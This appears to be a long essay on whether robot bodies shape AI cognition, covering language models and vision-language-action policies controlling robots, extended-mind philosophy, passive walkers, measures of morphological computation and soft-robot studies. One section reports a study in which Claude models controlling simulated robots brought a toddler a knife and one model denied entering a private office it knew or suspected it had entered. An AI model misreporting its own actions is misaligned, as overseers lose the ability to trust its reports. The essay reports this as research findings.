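The best evidence that bodies are interchangeable comes from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which used Astra with eight robot configurations without changing the model's weights. The configurations included single and paired arms, grippers and jointed hands, a wheeled robot and a humanoid.

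But the model rarely controls the body directly. Astra did worse when it set joint angles than when it specified where the gripper should go and left the rest to other software. That software is the abstraction layer Hoffmann and Patni criticized. For legs, it usually includes a learned controller. Berman and colleagues had several models control the type of humanoid used in AA-Robotics-Sim, and none got it to stand up from a collapsed position. Balancing it in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced less than one every two seconds, so the team paused the simulation between commands. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports that 30 seconds of locomotion took 250 calls to GPT-6 Astra of about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours with the physics paused.

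A perfect walking score is evidence about the language model only to the extent that the model, rather than a ready-made walking controller, keeps the robot upright. Such a controller typically learns to walk in one kind of body and can be useless in another. In a combined system, the controller may be strongly tied to its body even though the language model isn't.

Success at slow work with a fixed arm no longer depends on a supplied policy. The models that Berman and colleagues tested completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks when they moved an arm directly. They did far better when a VLA proposed the movements, though still worse than the VLA did alone. Zhang and colleagues then showed that Astra could beat specialised policies without the help of a learned controller.

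### Do notes amount to learning from a body?

A model that practises with a humanoid and keeps its notes has gained something from that body. The notes might record that the thumb catches on the rack unless the hand tilts. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes similar files, although Astra made them by studying recorded demonstrations rather than by practising. They contained written advice, example movements, reference pictures, small programs and instructions for recovering from mistakes. On one humanoid benchmark, they raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. Astra also adjusted the stored movements when a work surface was 4 to 5 cm higher or lower than in the demonstrations.

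None of this altered the model's weights. Deleting the files would leave exactly the model that existed before, and another model could in principle read the same files and benefit from them. OpenVLA's training on robot data, by contrast, can't be removed by deleting a document. For the language model alone, the notes look more like a manual for the body than a way the body has shaped the model. But if the agent includes the files as well as the model, practice has lastingly changed part of the agent.

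The notes also seem to teach only narrow lessons so far. They helped less as tasks differed more from the demonstrations, and Zhang and colleagues found that showing Astra a single demonstration didn't help overall. Berman and colleagues had models plan a walking robot's whole route from a map, without a camera. A few practice runs helped on an easy course, but on a hard one neither of the two models they tested succeeded, even after twenty. They conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence of commands. A model that had learned how the robot moves should have been able to use that knowledge on the harder course too.

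### The same model with a knife in its gripper

If a body is only an interface, a model should also make the same choices with a robot as without one. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested this in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), using five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but often didn't when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so the results don't predict how often models would fail in a home.

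A supporter of the interface view can say that the model's values hadn't changed and that it only understood the situation less well, just as a person who gives a child a knife after mistaking it for a spoon hasn't become careless about children. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also attribute much of the problem to models failing to understand their surroundings.

That reply doesn't cover the 62 of 100 simulations in which Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. In these cases, the model had at least some of the relevant information. Controlling a robot may have affected its honesty, but so might any long task in which a model acts, makes mistakes and has to report on them. Running the same scenario as a long software task, with forbidden files in place of the private office, would help distinguish these explanations.

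## Is the body a cause of cognition or a part of it?

Even if controlling a robot makes a model less honest, the robot isn't necessarily part of the model's thinking, because a thing can affect a process from outside. Traffic noise affects how well someone does arithmetic, but it isn't part of the calculation. Philosophers distinguish causation from *constitution*, the relation of a part to its process.

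The four views disagree about how the body relates to cognition. On the interface view, the body is only a cause of cognition. On the representational view, the agent's representations of its body are part of its cognition, and the body matters because it causes them. Enactivists hold that a living body is itself part of cognition. Roboticists in Brooks's tradition treat the body as part of *behaviour*, but it's often unclear whether they would call that behaviour cognition.

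Most of the philosophical debate has been about objects outside the body, such as pencils and notebooks, but *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?* (Wheeler, 2013) asks whether people who gesture are ever literally thinking with their hands.

### The coupling-constitution fallacy

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa attack Andy Clark and David Chalmers's hypothesis that a person's mental states can extend into objects such as notebooks, known as the extended mind hypothesis. They accuse its supporters of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, inferring that X is part of a cognitive process from the fact that X is causally coupled to it. A nerve cell that releases a neurotransmitter makes a muscle contract, but the release isn't part of the contraction. Likewise, even if a gripper responded to every command from a VLA and affected every image the VLA received, it wouldn't follow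 that the gripper is part of the VLA's cognition.

Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of cognition depends on its nature, so answering the question requires a "mark of the cognitive", a criterion for what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process involving *non-derived content*. A stop sign has derived content because it means "stop" only by social convention, whereas a thought about a tree is about the tree without anyone having agreed that it is. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. They claim only that cognition doesn't extend into today's tools, not that it never could.

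This criterion gives odd results for a VLA. In the RT-2 example, the number 241 stands for a rise of 17.7 mm only because developers assigned the bins, so the model's commands have derived content, like stop signs. The network's internal states may have non-derived content, since training produced them and nobody assigned them meanings. But Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, objects that no one has a satisfactory account of when content is non-derived, so the criterion is a poor way to draw the boundary of cognition.

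### Block's objection to Noë

In 2005, Ned Block raised a similar objection to Noë's book *Action in Perception*, which claims that sensorimotor knowledge is part of what constitutes perceptual awareness. Block thought Noë had mistaken action's causal contribution to perception for a constitutive one. Moving one's eyes may help one see a cup, as switching on a lamp does, without being part of the seeing. In an earlier commentary, *Behaviorism Revisited*, Block had argued that a major strand of O'Regan and Noë's theory was an unusual form of behaviourism, the doctrine that explains mental states in terms of behaviour.

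The objection is most damaging to the version of Noë's view on which perception is bodily activity. If perception is sensorimotor knowledge instead, that knowledge may all be in the brain, and the constitutive claim could be true without the eyes or limbs being part of seeing. The claim would then give no reason to count a robot's arm as part of its perception.

### Clark's reply from functional role

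Clark denies that he committed the fallacy. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, he parodies the pencil joke with a neuron in V4, an area of a monkey's visual cortex. The neuron is part of the system with which the monkey sees a spiral, though it would be absurd to say that the neuron itself thinks there is a spiral in front of the monkey. A part of a cognitive system therefore doesn't have to be cognitive by itself, and Clark says he invoked coupling only to explain how something becomes part of such a system.

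Only some kinds of coupling are enough to make something part of cognition. Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with a memory disorder who writes addresses in a notebook. They count the notebook as part of his memory because he always has it with him, trusts its entries more or less automatically and can look things up easily. The entries guide his behaviour as remembered addresses guide other people's.

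Clark and Chalmers proposed that a part of the world belongs to a cognitive process if it does something we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head. By that principle, a soft gripper might count as part of a robot's cognition, depending on how finely its job is described. In a coarse description, the gripper finds a stable grip, just as a robot that calculates contact points does. A finer description distinguishes them, because the calculating robot can work out a grip before it moves and compare it with alternatives, which the soft fingers can't do. Kaplan finds no independent reason to prefer either description. Clark's reply therefore clears him of the fallacy, but it doesn't show that any particular robot body is part of a mind.

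### The argument from continuous coupling

Supporters of dynamical systems theory, which describes how quantities change together over time, argue that some couplings are too close to divide into a cognitive part and an outside cause. A small mathematical example shows why. Let x stand for a state of the controller and y for a state of the body, and suppose that

dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x.

Holding y fixed at any value other than zero makes x move steadily in one direction, and holding x fixed instead does the same to y. When both are free to change, they repeat a cycle. The cycle is a property of the two together, so it would be arbitrary to call x the process and y an influence on it.

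In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) answered the charge of fallacy with a minimal model. They used artificial evolution to produce two simulated agents coupled by sound. But a critic can accept the mathematics and still ask why the combined system counts as cognitive. A heater and a room also go through a cycle together, which makes the room part of a heating system but not part of a mind.

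Building on a proposal by Herbert Simon, John Haugeland judged whether two parts are separate components by how closely they interact. The more densely they interact, the less separate they are, so a boundary falls where interaction is thin, as at a plug. Haugeland argued that tens of millions of nerve pathways connect a person's brain with the muscles and sensors of the arm, so nobody could cleanly swap the arm for another, and brain and arm aren't separate components.

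Kaplan has two good objections. First, the connection may not need to be so dense. In 2008, Velliste and colleagues used signals from only 20 to 60 neurons in the motor cortex to make a prosthetic arm reach competently. Second, strength of coupling doesn't distinguish parts from necessary conditions. A toaster, for example, depends completely on electric current, but the power station isn't part of the toaster.

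Even if Haugeland is right about people, most robots count as separate from their models under the criterion. Each RT-2 command sets seven values, each chosen from 256 bins, for a total of 56 bits. At three commands a second, the model sends the arm 168 bits a second. Camera images carry far more data to the model, but they also pass through a connection that engineers can unplug.

### A test that works in both directions

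Neuroscientists have a practical version of this problem, because they have to work out which of the many things that affect a task are parts of the mechanism behind it. The philosopher Carl Craver described how they do it in 2007, and Kaplan applied the description to the boundaries of cognition. The test is called *mutual manipulability*. Let φ be the state of a suspected part and ψ the performance of the whole. The part is a component if

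1. intervening to change φ changes ψ, and
2. intervening to change ψ, for example by starting the task, changes φ.

Each intervention has to be clean, meaning that it affects the second variable only through the first. Craver also required φ to belong to something located within the whole. Kaplan left this condition out. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022), which Kaplan co-wrote, calls the omission regrettable.

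Gravity passes the first half of the test and fails the second. When experimenters roughly doubled or halved the gravitational force on people reaching for targets, the reaches changed, but reaching doesn't change gravity. Kaplan therefore classes gravity as a background condition. Nagarjuna and Karnam would disagree, because they treat gravity as one of the parameters of an agent's own dynamics. Kaplan also classes the heart, which supplies the brain with oxygen, as a background condition. Stopping the heart stops a person from recognising objects, but making it beat faster doesn't change how they recognise them.

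Eye movements have a better claim to being part of cognition. Dana Ballard and colleagues had people copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. People kept looking back at the pattern, once for a block's colour and again for its position, instead of memorising it. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they took about three times as long. Kaplan concludes that eye movements are a component of the mechanism, because doing the task produces them and preventing them impairs performance.

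Meeting Kaplan's two conditions is evidence that something is a component. He intended them to be sufficient but not necessary, so something that fails to meet them may still be one.

### Three changes to one robot arm

Suppose a VLA controls a robot arm to pick up a cup. The arm has a camera on its wrist and a compliant gripper with soft fingers of adjustable stiffness. An engineer tries three changes: covering the camera, loosening the gripper, and replacing the arm with one that has different joints. The experiment and its results are hypothetical.

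Mutual manipulability alone is too weak a test for a robot's sensors. Covering the camera makes the robot miss the cup, and starting a grasp changes the camera's images, so the camera would count as a component even if it only delivered pictures. The engineer therefore also needs to supply the missing signals another way and see whether performance recovers.

| Change | Result that suggests an input | Result that suggests a background condition | Result that suggests a component of the grasp |
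|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the wrist camera | Success recovers with live images from a second camera on a preset path | Success recovers with any ordinary wrist picture, even an old one | Success recovers only if the robot can steer its own view |
| Loosen the gripper | Success recovers when the model receives the finger readings it used to get | Success is the same at any stiffness, as long as the fingers close | Success varies with stiffness although the commands stay the same, and the fingers deform to fit each cup |
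| Replace the arm | Success recovers when software converts the new joint readings to the old format | Any arm that can reach the cup does equally well | Success depends on how far the arm gives under load, although the commanded path is the same |

Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time with its camera uncovered and 30% with it covered. The drop alone shows little, because the network may never have received a black image in training and may respond badly to one whatever the task. If an old picture from the same camera restores success to 80%, the policy was not using the current view. If it needs live images, but a camera moving on a preset path can supply them, the camera is an input. A third result, which would resemble Ballard's, is that live images help only when the policy controls the camera's movement. A policy that tilts its wrist to look behind a vase, for example, does part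 of its perceiving by moving, and a camera on a preset path can't replace that.

The gripper is the most likely of the three to be part of the grasp. If the model aims 8 mm too far to the left, stiff fingers might knock the cup over, while softer ones given the same commands would bend and close around it. The soft fingers would then have corrected an error that the model did not detect. Comparing the size of this contribution with the controller's is a separate problem that requires a numerical measure.

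Replacing the arm is the least informative change, because it alters the lengths, weights, joint limits and often the camera position all at once. If the VLA succeeds with the new arm, the old one could still have been a component, just as a torch's old battery was part of the torch before it was replaced. If the VLA fails, the reason may be that it learned movements that suit the old arm. The old arm would then have shaped the policy in the past, but that wouldn't make it part of what the policy does now.

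### The model's processing or the completed grasp

All the results in the table concern the whole grasp. If "cognition" means only the model's processing, a different experiment is needed to test the body's role. The engineer records every input the model receives during a successful grasp, then disconnects the robot and plays the recording back, with the same random noise if the model uses any. The network should go through the same internal states and issue the same commands. Loosening the gripper or removing the arm during the playback will change nothing in the network. The camera, gripper and arm are therefore causes of the processing but not components of it.

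The playback shows that the robot lies outside a boundary drawn at the model's inputs, but it gives no reason to draw the boundary there, as the interface view does. The same trick works inside the network. If the engineer records what the first half of the layers passes to the second half and plays that back with the first half switched off, the second half will run as before, but nobody would conclude from this that the first half isn't part of the model's cognition.

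If cognition includes the completed grasp, the playback omits most of the process, since the cup is never lifted. The gripper can then be a component of cognition for the reasons listed in the table. A roboticist and a supporter of the interface view could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the gripper is part of the robot's cognition.

### When one intervention changes both

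The second half of the test has a more technical problem. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate it with the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The folding consists of cells releasing potassium, losing pressure and collapsing. A clean intervention on the folding would have to affect the cells only by way of the folding. But any change to the whole is also a change to at least one of its parts, so a touch doesn't fold the leaves first and then make the cells release potassium as a further effect. The intervention is therefore "fat-handed", meaning that it reaches its second target by a route that doesn't go through the first.

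The same problem arises when someone tells the robot to pick up the cup. Moving the fingers is part of producing the grasp, so the instruction doesn't produce a grasp that then moves the fingers.

In *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that if the test requires clean interventions, nothing can pass it, not even the brain. If it allows fat-handed interventions, which may affect a process and its supposed component separately, the results can't show whether the component is really part of the process. For example, when people are told to copy blocks and their eyes start to move, the eye movements may be part of the copying, or the instruction may have caused both separately. They argue that for every account that treats something as a component, another account fits the same data with common causes alone.

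In their view, experiments can still refute a claim of constitution. If the link between two things is causal, an experimenter should be able to break it. The playback does this by holding the images fixed, so that the gripper no longer affects the network. If every attempt to break the link fails, constitution would explain why. Baumgartner and Casini base their theory on this inference in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, arguing that constitution is the best explanation of a coupling that can't be broken. But Baumgartner and Wilutzky point out that an account with only causes is simpler, so the choice depends on whether one values simplicity or explanatory power more.

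Gillett and colleagues reply that mutual manipulability describes the evidence scientists use to identify components and was never meant to define what a component is. They add that researchers don't treat the unavoidable link between a whole and its parts as a flaw in an experiment. Craver has since accepted that the original account was imprecise about what it means to intervene on a whole, and he revised it with two colleagues in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021).

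This defence works for ordinary science, where researchers usually agree on what the whole is. Once an engineer has decided to study the grasp, the gripper is clearly part of it, and the test can separate features that matter, such as stiffness, from those that don't, such as paint colour. The defence is less helpful when researchers disagree about what the whole is. Krickel concludes in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that the test alone can't determine whether cognition extends beyond the brain.

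### More than one boundary

Perhaps cognition has no single boundary. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* proposes using Markov blankets, a concept from statistics. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket around a system if, once B is known, the system's internal states I and the external states E carry no further information about each other:

p(I, E | B) = p(I | B) × p(E | B)

The inputs and outputs of the robot's model might form one Markov blanket, with the network inside and everything else outside. A larger blanket might run around the arm, where the fingers and camera meet the world, enclosing the network, the motors and the gripper. The paper concludes that the mind's boundary is "nested and multiscale" and sometimes extends into the environment.

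Nesting suits the way engineers already work. They would look mainly inside the model to explain why a robot reached for the wrong cup, but they would have to include the fingers to explain why an egg survived a badly aimed grasp. But a heater has inputs and outputs too, so we still need a further reason to call what happens inside a particular blanket cognition. And even if the choice of boundary depends on what we want to explain, some choices are worse than others. An account of the egg that left out the fingers would be wrong about why it survived.

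### What experiments can decide

Once people agree on a boundary, they can test most of their remaining disagreements by experiment. They can find out whether a policy uses what its wrist camera shows or merely needs some image in that input, whether it moves in order to see, and whether soft fingers correct its errors. They can also test whether the body affects the model only through signals that a recording could replace. But these experiments can't settle whether picking up a cup is thinking or only a result of thinking. Enactivists would consider the results irrelevant anyway, because they hold that the arm would have to be alive to be part of cognition.

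The distinction between cause and part matters for one of the two ways a robot can be strongly embodied, in which its body is part of its cognition. Whether the body counts as part depends on where one draws the boundary of cognition, and supporters of the interface view can always draw it at the model's inputs. The other way requires only a causal claim, that the body has lastingly formed the robot's cognition. If months of handling cups have changed how a network represents them, Adams and Aizawa could agree that the body caused the change without giving up any of their argument.

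## How much of the control the body does

Soft fingers that bend around a cup can correct a badly aimed grasp. People who disagree about whether this counts as thinking can still ask how much the fingers contributed to the grasp. Roboticists call it *morphological computation* when a body's physics contributes behaviour that a controller would otherwise have to produce. Some dislike the name, but the effect is real, and the passive walker is its most extreme case.

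### Walking without a controller

McGeer's walker has two stiff legs, curved feet and a hinge at the hip. In *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990), the explanation of its gait begins with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim. The wheel tips from one spoke to the next and loses some speed whenever a spoke hits the ground. On level ground it soon stops, but on a slope gravity speeds it up again between impacts. If v is the speed just before an impact, η the fraction of speed that the wheel keeps, and G the gain from descending to the next spoke, then

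v²(next) = η² v² + G.

The wheel settles at the speed where it loses as much energy at each impact as it gains from the slope. If it rolls faster, it loses more than it gains and slows down, and if it rolls more slowly, it speeds up. For a wheel comparable to McGeer's biped, the formula gives an η of about 0.86. If that wheel starts 20% too fast, it is about 15% too fast after one impact, 11% after two and 9% after three.

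A biped has only two legs, so the rear leg has to swing forward in time to take the next step. It hangs from the hip like a pendulum, so gravity and the distribution of its mass set the timing, which hardly depends on how far the leg swings. In McGeer's idealised version, a step takes about two-thirds of a full pendulum cycle, whatever its length. The curved feet also help, because the standing leg rolls over its foot like a section of wheel and loses less energy when the other foot lands. With pointed feet, the machine needs a steeper slope.

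McGeer's test machine had legs about half a metre long. On a slope of 2.5%, it took a step every 0.63 seconds and walked at 0.46 m/s. Someone started it by hand, and it settled into its gait after a few steps. McGeer calculated that an error in its speed would shrink to about 70% of its size with each step, close to the 74% for small errors in the wheel. An error in step length shrinks more slowly, to 83% of its size with each step, and a step that is too long leads to one that is too short.

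Nothing in the machine measured its speed or controlled when it stepped. Its small motors only lifted the feet clear of the ground, and they wasted about 3 joules a step, fifteen times the energy lost in the walking itself. McGeer's calculations showed that passive knees could lift the feet instead.

The design works only within narrow limits. A little friction in the hip can make walking impossible, and moving the legs' centre of mass by a few millimetres noticeably changes how the machine starts. Many such walkers tolerate an error of only a few percent in the standing leg's starting speed. *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* (Coleman and Ruina, 1997) describes a walker that is stable when it moves but topples from every standing position. The simulations that guided its design had not predicted that it would be stable in motion.

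A passive walker can't turn round, climb or fetch a cup. McGeer saw it as something to build on, and recalled that the Wright brothers had studied gliders before they added an engine.

### Putting a number on the body's share

Most robots fall somewhere between the passive walker and a machine whose motors dictate every movement. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, proposed a measure for these cases. Let W be the present state of the body and its surroundings, A the signal that the controller sends to the motors, and W′ the next state. The measure is the conditional mutual information

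I(W′; W | A) = H(W′ | A) − H(W′ | W, A),

where H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows only the command. The second is what remains once they also know the present state. The difference is what the present state adds. Zahedi and Ay then divide by the logarithm of the number of possible states, so that the result runs from 0 to 1.

This measure depends only on the commands that reach the motors, so the controller's complexity doesn't affect it, even when the controller is a VLA with billions of parameters.

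Suppose W and A are each one bit, set by independent fair coin flips. Three simple devices then give the following results.

- **An obedient gripper** opens or closes as commanded, so W′ = A. Anyone who knows the command knows the next state, and the present state adds 0 bits.
- **A jammed gripper** stays as it is, so W′ = W. The command says nothing about the next state, and the present state says everything, so the measure gives 1 bit.
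- **A retractable pen** changes state when someone presses the button and otherwise stays as it is, so W′ = W XOR A. Anyone who knows only whether there was a press has a 50% chance of guessing where the tip is. The present state removes that uncertainty, so the measure again gives 1 bit.

The pen's score is misleading, because the press matters as much as the earlier position. Someone who knows only the earlier position also has a 50% chance of guessing right, and learning about the press adds 1 bit of information. The measure gives the pen and the jammed gripper the same score, although commands control the pen and have no effect on the gripper.

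Zahedi and Ay also offered a second measure, which subtracts the command's contribution, I(W′; A | W), scaled in the same way, from 1. It gives the pen 0. To settle the disagreement between the two measures, Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, split the information about the next state into four parts: what only the present state provides, what only the command provides, what either provides, and what only the two together provide. The original measure is the sum of the first and last parts. They recommend using the first part alone, which they call unique information.

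| Device | Present state, given the command | One minus the command's contribution | Unique information of the present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient gripper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jammed gripper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retractable pen | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zero isn't obviously right for the pen either, because the latch inside it stores the position of the tip. Without the latch, a controller would have to keep track of that position and hold the tip in place. When body and command produce a result together, any measure that assigns the result to only one of them will be wrong.

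The jammed gripper shows a different problem, because it gets the maximum score on all three measures but is useless. Zahedi and Ay acknowledge that they don't measure the quality of behaviour, so a high score is good only if the robot also succeeds at its task.

For robots that react to what they see, the most serious difficulty is that commands depend on the present state. Suppose a controller senses the jammed gripper's position and always sends the matching command. The command now reveals the state, so the state adds no further information, and the score drops from 1 bit to 0 although the gripper is as jammed as before. In Zahedi and Ay's earlier experiments, the score also fell to zero as commands depended more closely on the state. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh point out that unique information must then fall too, since it is one part of that score. To measure the body's share in a robot run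 by a VLA, an engineer would therefore need to vary the commands independently of the scene, such as by adding random disturbances. The engineer would also need a separate record of the body's state, because W combines the soft fingers with the cup and the table.

### Is any of this computation?

Researchers disagree about whether soft bodies compute, for example whether the grains in a coffee-bag gripper calculate the grip as it settles around an egg. Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation for Morphological Computation with Compliant Bodies*, describe soft body parts as "potential computational resources", but Müller and Hoffmann (2017), in *What Is Morphological Computation?*, think this description is rarely accurate.

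On one account, a physical system computes, in a useful sense, when someone encodes an abstract problem in its physical state, lets the physics run, and decodes the answer. A passive walker has no abstract problem to solve, so on this account it does not compute. If every physical process counted as a computation, the walker would compute too, but saying so would mean only that it is a physical process.

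The popular idea that the brain "offloads" computation to the body is no better. The walker has no brain to offload anything. A gecko has one, but without the fine hairs that let its feet cling to glass, it would fall off however large its brain was. Müller and Hoffmann also point out that if the body merely performs a computation, a conventional computer could presumably perform it instead, and the body would be dispensable, which undermines the position of those who describe the body's role as computation.

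They therefore sort the examples into those where the body makes control easier, such as the walker and the coffee-bag gripper, and those where it makes perception easier, such as the housefly's unevenly spaced eye. The eye is closer to computing because it transforms an input into a form that later circuits can use, but nobody gives it an abstract problem to solve.

They do accept a few examples as computation. In physical reservoir computing, researchers feed a signal into a complicated springy object, measure how it moves, and train only a simple readout that combines the measurements. The object does a job that a neural network could also do, and the researchers read off the result. Hauser and colleagues simulated networks of dozens of masses and springs that generated the leg movements for four gaits of a four-legged animal. Other researchers have used a bucket of water and a silicone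 arm modelled on an octopus's.

Müller and Hoffmann's distinction seems right, and it weakens one argument about the interface view. The coffee grounds remove the need to calculate contact points rather than calculating them by other means. This counts against a functionalist who might credit the grounds with the intelligence that another robot uses for the calculation.

A good body doesn't remove the need for a good controller, though. Müller and Hoffmann cite a study by Rückert and Neumann, who balanced a simulated four-link pendulum and varied its lengths, friction and stiffness. Simple controllers worked for some of the bodies, but more complex controllers did much better across the different bodies.

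### Bodies that are easier to learn with

A body can also help by making a skill quicker to learn. *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) tested this with simulated animals that had a sphere for a head and cylinders for limbs. The design rules allowed about 10¹⁸ different bodies. Each run started with 576 of them, and every body learned to move by reinforcement learning. The program then repeatedly picked four bodies, copied the most successful one with a small change, such as an extra pair of limbs or a heavier leg, and trained the copy the same way. It also removed the oldest bodies. A run covered about ten generations and 4,000 bodies, each of which practised for 5 million steps, and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

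Offspring inherited their parent's body but nothing that the parent had learned. Any improvement in learning therefore had to come from the body.

Gupta and colleagues evolved some populations of bodies on flat ground, others on hills, steps and rubble, and others that had to push a box across such terrain. They then took the ten best bodies from each environment and had them learn eight new tasks from scratch, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing environment beat those from flat ground in seven of the eight tasks. When all the bodies had only a fifth as much practice, those from both harder environments beat those from flat ground in every task.

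Later generations also needed less practice than their ancestors to reach the same standard. Biologists have long suspected that when slow learning is a disadvantage, selection favours whatever speeds it up, so that descendants can do early in life what their ancestors learned late. They call this the Baldwin effect. Gupta and colleagues attribute the faster learning to bodies that were more stable and used less energy, although the experiment did not reward saving energy.

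Later experiments evolved body and controller together and found related effects. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2022) reports that robots that could learn took 8 generations to reach speeds that took 21 generations through evolution alone, though they used many more trials. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023) compares evolved bodies with random ones that received the same kind of inherited controllers. The benefit from learning grew over the generations in both groups, but faster with evolved bodies, so the inherited controllers can explain some of the improvement but apparently not all of it.

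These results are the best evidence that a body can affect learning and not just movement, but they come from controllers that started with no knowledge. A VLA starts with a great deal of knowledge about cups and shelves, none of it from its robot, so a better body might speed up only the part of its training that concerns movement. Engineers also have few tools for designing such a body. Hoffmann and Müller write in *Simple or complex bodies?* that methods for tuning a robot's shape and materials lag behind methods for developing controllers.

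### Telling an arm where to go or how hard to push

How far a VLA can use its body's physics depends partly on what its commands specify. Most VLAs command a position or a change of position, and the arm's own controller moves the gripper until it reaches the target. The controller corrects any deviation caused by a springy joint or an unexpected contact. An arm that did this perfectly would behave like the obedient gripper, and its body would score 0 bits. Hoffmann and Patni's complaint about gripper commands stems from this problem.

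A torque command specifies how hard a motor should turn a joint. The movement depends on the arm's weight and springiness and on whatever it touches. That gives the body more influence, but the model also has more to get right. If the model sends slightly too little torque, the arm sags, whereas a position controller would correct the error.

Engineers can also choose something in between, called compliance control, in which the arm behaves like a spring attached to the target position:

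force = stiffness × (target position − actual position)

Suppose a model commands the gripper to move down to a table that is 8 mm higher than the model estimated. With a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, the gripper presses on the table with 40 newtons, about the weight of 4 kg. With 500 newtons per metre, it presses with 4 newtons, which probably wouldn't break a cup between the gripper and the table. A model that could set the stiffness as well as the target could push a plug firmly into a socket and wipe a glass gently. RT-2's seven numbers don't include stiffness, so whoever configured the arm sets it.

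### Vision-language-action models on soft robots

Su, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Embodiment Gaps*, ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT (a faster successor to OpenVLA) and π0, on a soft arm called Embuddy. The arm is a metre tall, weighs 5 kg, and has three flexible plastic segments that bend when motors pull on tendons. Without further training, both models failed. They commanded movements suited to a rigid arm, and Embuddy got stuck when a segment reached its bending limit.

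Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on 50 to 100 demonstrations eliminated the difference in success rate between Embuddy and a standard rigid arm on two tasks that involved putting food on a plate. When the model had to choose between an orange and a carton of milk, it succeeded 70% of the time with either robot. With only ten trials per task, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

The equal scores suggest that the model gained little from the softness in these tasks. The model still commanded changes in the gripper's position, which other software converted into tendon lengths by assuming that each segment bends into a smooth arc. The softness did let Embuddy give way when a person held it back or pushed it away for about five seconds, after which it returned to its path and finished the task.

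Torque commands don't ensure that a model uses a soft body well either. *ManiSoft* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a soft arm that policies control directly through torques along its length. OpenVLA-OFT completed 30.4% of tasks in tidy scenes and 27.0% in scenes with obstacles and varied lighting. A smaller policy without language pretraining completed 31.6% in the tidy scenes but only 2.2% in the others.

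A soft arm is useful here mainly because it can bend around an obstacle, but in one type of failure that Wei and colleagues describe, OpenVLA-OFT stretched the arm straight towards the target and hit the obstacle. Softness also made the arm harder to control, because a sharply bent arm pulls back towards its resting shape. The policy had to supply enough torque to hold the bend, plus a little more to move. It had to estimate the bend from images alone, and a small error could cancel that extra torque.

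The training data may be part of the cause. The demonstrations came from a planner that chose a series of gripper positions and a second program that found torques to reach them. A policy that imitates these demonstrations learns to send torques, but mostly as a way to reach gripper positions. Wei and colleagues suggest adding more demonstrations with obstacles.

### A robot that did better without looking

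Of the soft robots described here, the one in *SWIM* (Liu, Aung and colleagues, 2026) leaves the most control to its body. It is shaped like a tapering spiral, with 24 flexible joints and only two tendons. *SWIM* adapts OpenVLA-OFT to send one torque command to each tendon. Two numbers can't specify the angles of 24 joints, so the body's shape and stiffness, and anything it touches, determine how it curls.

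Liu and colleagues trained the model in simulation and then tested it on the real robot in two ways. In the first, the model received camera images and issued new commands as the robot moved. In the second, the camera captured the scene once, and software recreated it in a simulator, where the model carried out the whole task. The real robot then replayed the recorded commands without further input from the camera or the model.

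| Task | In simulation | Real robot, with new images | Real robot, replaying commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curl up in a given direction | 100% | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Reach towards a named object | 96% | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrap around a named object | 88% | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The replayed commands can't change, so if the object isn't quite where the simulator put it, only the body can adapt. Liu and colleagues credit the body's compliance for this. Compliance probably helps, but the comparison doesn't show how much. The model had trained on simulated images, so it may have handled real ones poorly, and it took about 0.7 seconds to respond, by which time the robot had moved. Replaying the commands avoids both problems, and might have helped a stiff robot too. The target objects were also fixed in place, so a clumsy approach couldn't knock them away. Replaying the same commands on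 versions of the robot with different stiffness would be a better test.

During training, the model also had to predict where four points along the robot's body would appear in the image. Without this training task, its success at grasping in simulation fell from 88% to 78%, and at reaching from 96% to 90%. After training, Liu and colleagues discarded the part of the network that made these predictions, so the benefit must have come from changes in the part that also produces the commands. On the representational view, this is a small step towards strong embodiment, because the model did better by learning about the shape of its own body.

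### Contact that the model doesn't feel

None of these three systems gave its model touch or force readings. Wei and colleagues supplied only pictures, Su and colleagues added the gripper's position, and Liu and colleagues added tendon lengths. The body can adapt to a contact even when the model has no information about it.

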